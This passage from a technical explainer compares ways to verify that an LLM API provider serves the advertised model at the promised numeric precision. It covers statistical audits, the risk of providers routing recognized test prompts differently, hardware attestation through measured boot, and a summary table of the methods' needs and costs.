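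API-TAIL shows the same pattern. With 200 short replies and a 10% share, it always detected DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in place of Qwen3.8-27B, but it detected the previous Qwen release in only 33% of audits, or 62% with 400 replies. Mei and colleagues also calibrated versions of the two older tests, Gao's and Zhu's, on the same broad set of honest configurations. Neither ever detected a 10% share with 200 short replies.

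Real routing may also come in bursts. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, IRIS always detected a 30% share when the gateway chose independently for each request, but only 77% of the time when the gateway switched in blocks of about 16 requests. The auditor should spread its queries over time, because a provider that quantizes only at busy hours would pass every test run at night.

A provider that recognizes test prompts can also evade detection by sending them to the advertised model and everything else to a cheaper one. A request for 16 random bits is easy to recognize because few ordinary customers make one. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding such a request to a normal task, which makes it harder to filter out. Checking ordinary replies chosen after delivery is safer, as with sampled proofs, and replay under a shared seed allows this.

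### Hardware attestation

Cai and colleagues see the difficulty of detecting partial routing as a reason to use trusted hardware instead. In hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement about the software and files loaded on the machine. The customer checks the signature and compares the statement with the expected values, without examining any replies.

The process usually starts with a measured boot. Before each component starts, the one before it computes its hash and adds it to a running value:

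new value = hash(old value, hash of the next component).

The sequence might go from the firmware to the operating system and then to the serving program. Software can extend the running value but can't reset it while the machine is on. Replacing any component changes the final value.

The serving program can then hash the weight files as it loads them and extend the measurement with the hash. The customer sends a nonce, and the chip signs a report containing the nonce and the measurements. The nonce prevents the provider from reusing an old report. The manufacturer's certificate shows that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip.

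The report also has to be tied to the customer's connection. Otherwise the provider could use one correctly configured machine to produce reports and other machines to answer customers. A common solution is to create an encryption key inside the protected machine and include the key's fingerprint in the signed report. Then only that machine can read the customer's prompt and answer over the encrypted connection.

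Attestation suits closed models because the customer needs only the hash of the weights. Like a weight commitment, the hash can link an evaluator's test results to later replies. However, someone with access to the weights still has to confirm that the hashed file is the promised checkpoint.

### What a weight hash misses

A hash of a BF16 file shows that the program loaded that file, but the program can easily quantize the weights afterwards. For the two 8B models in their tests, Karvonen and colleagues produced the 4-bit and FP8 versions by changing one option when starting vLLM. Another option switched the attention cache to FP8. The stored checkpoint stayed the same, so its hash would have matched in every case.

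The attestation has to cover everything that determines the arithmetic: the serving program, its libraries and kernels, and the startup options. It also has to rule out later changes, such as an administrator logging in and restarting the server with other settings. If the measurement includes the weights but the options come from an unmeasured file, the provider can quantize the model without changing the measurement.

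A matching hash shows only that the measured program hasn't changed, so customers also need to know what the program does. The provider can publish the source code with instructions for building the identical file, or let a trusted auditor inspect the code. Whoever inspects the code has to confirm that it uses the promised formats for weights, activations, cache and sums.

With all this in place, attestation can distinguish formats that statistical tests can't, such as BF16 and a very accurate 8-bit version. It can't detect mistakes in approved software. For example, a server with the compiler fault that Anthropic described in 2025 would still have produced a valid report if the expected measurements included the faulty compiler's output.

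Recent server processors from Intel and AMD have protected modes of this kind, as do NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs from the H100 onwards. The processor and GPU must each attest, and they encrypt the data that passes between them. A large model spread over many GPUs needs the same protection on every device and connection. The slowdown depends on how much data crosses those connections, but it is much smaller than the slowdown from generating a cryptographic proof.

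The main weakness of hardware attestation is that the provider being checked usually has physical control of the machine or rents it from someone who does. Researchers have extracted signing keys from server processors by attaching equipment to the memory connections, and anyone with such a key can sign a false report. Firmware faults can also allow false reports until the manufacturer fixes them and withdraws the affected keys. Customers should therefore check that the report comes from up-to-date firmware, but they still have to trust the manufacturer and the data centre's physical security.

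### Choosing among the methods

A customer of an open model can start with greedy replay, which requires nothing from the provider and can detect even an FP8 cache. Of these methods, only attestation can establish a closed model's precision without giving an outsider the weights. Outside tests can help decide which providers to investigate.

| Method | What the verifier needs | What it has to trust | Precision changes detected | Cost |
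|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Weights; greedy replies or a shared seed | Its reference run and choice of honest configurations | 4-bit weights in 300 to 1,000 tokens; FP8 cache in several thousand | One pass over each reply |
| Activation-DiFR | Weights; fingerprints from the provider | The same, and that the advertised model wrote the text | 4-bit weights in 2 to 4 tokens; FP8 cache in about 16 | One pass; from under 1 to about 7 bytes per token |
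| TOPLOC | Weights; fingerprints from the provider | The same as for Activation-DiFR | Unreliable with its original threshold; good with one calibrated for the model | One pass; two to four times as much data as Activation-DiFR |
| Model Equality Testing | Samples from a trusted copy | The copy, and that the provider doesn't recognize the test | Differences at 11 of 31 endpoints, with causes unknown | 200 to 250 requests per test, and as many reference samples |
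| Rank-based uniformity test | A local copy | The same | Not reliable for 8-bit versions | About 100 requests and 10,000 local replies |
| IRIS | Answers from known endpoints | The same | FP4 against FP8 in one model, but also differences at equal stated precision | 80 requests per prompt type in the comparison of providers |
| Single-token fingerprints | Answers from a trusted endpoint | The same | No controlled test | About 120 to 240 one-word answers |
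| API-TAIL | A local copy | The set of honest configurations | None intended for FP8 or INT4, which count as honest | 200 requests, under $0.16, and 2 to 8 minutes on a GPU |
| Ventor-QTest | A trusted endpoint that reveals probabilities | That endpoint | Differences at six of six outside services, with causes unknown | 600 one-token requests and 20 long replies, plus about 10,000 reference requests |
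| Attestation | A signed report and the expected measurements | The chip maker, the approved software and physical security | Any change in measured files or settings; none in unmeasured ones | Special hardware, a software audit and some loss of speed |
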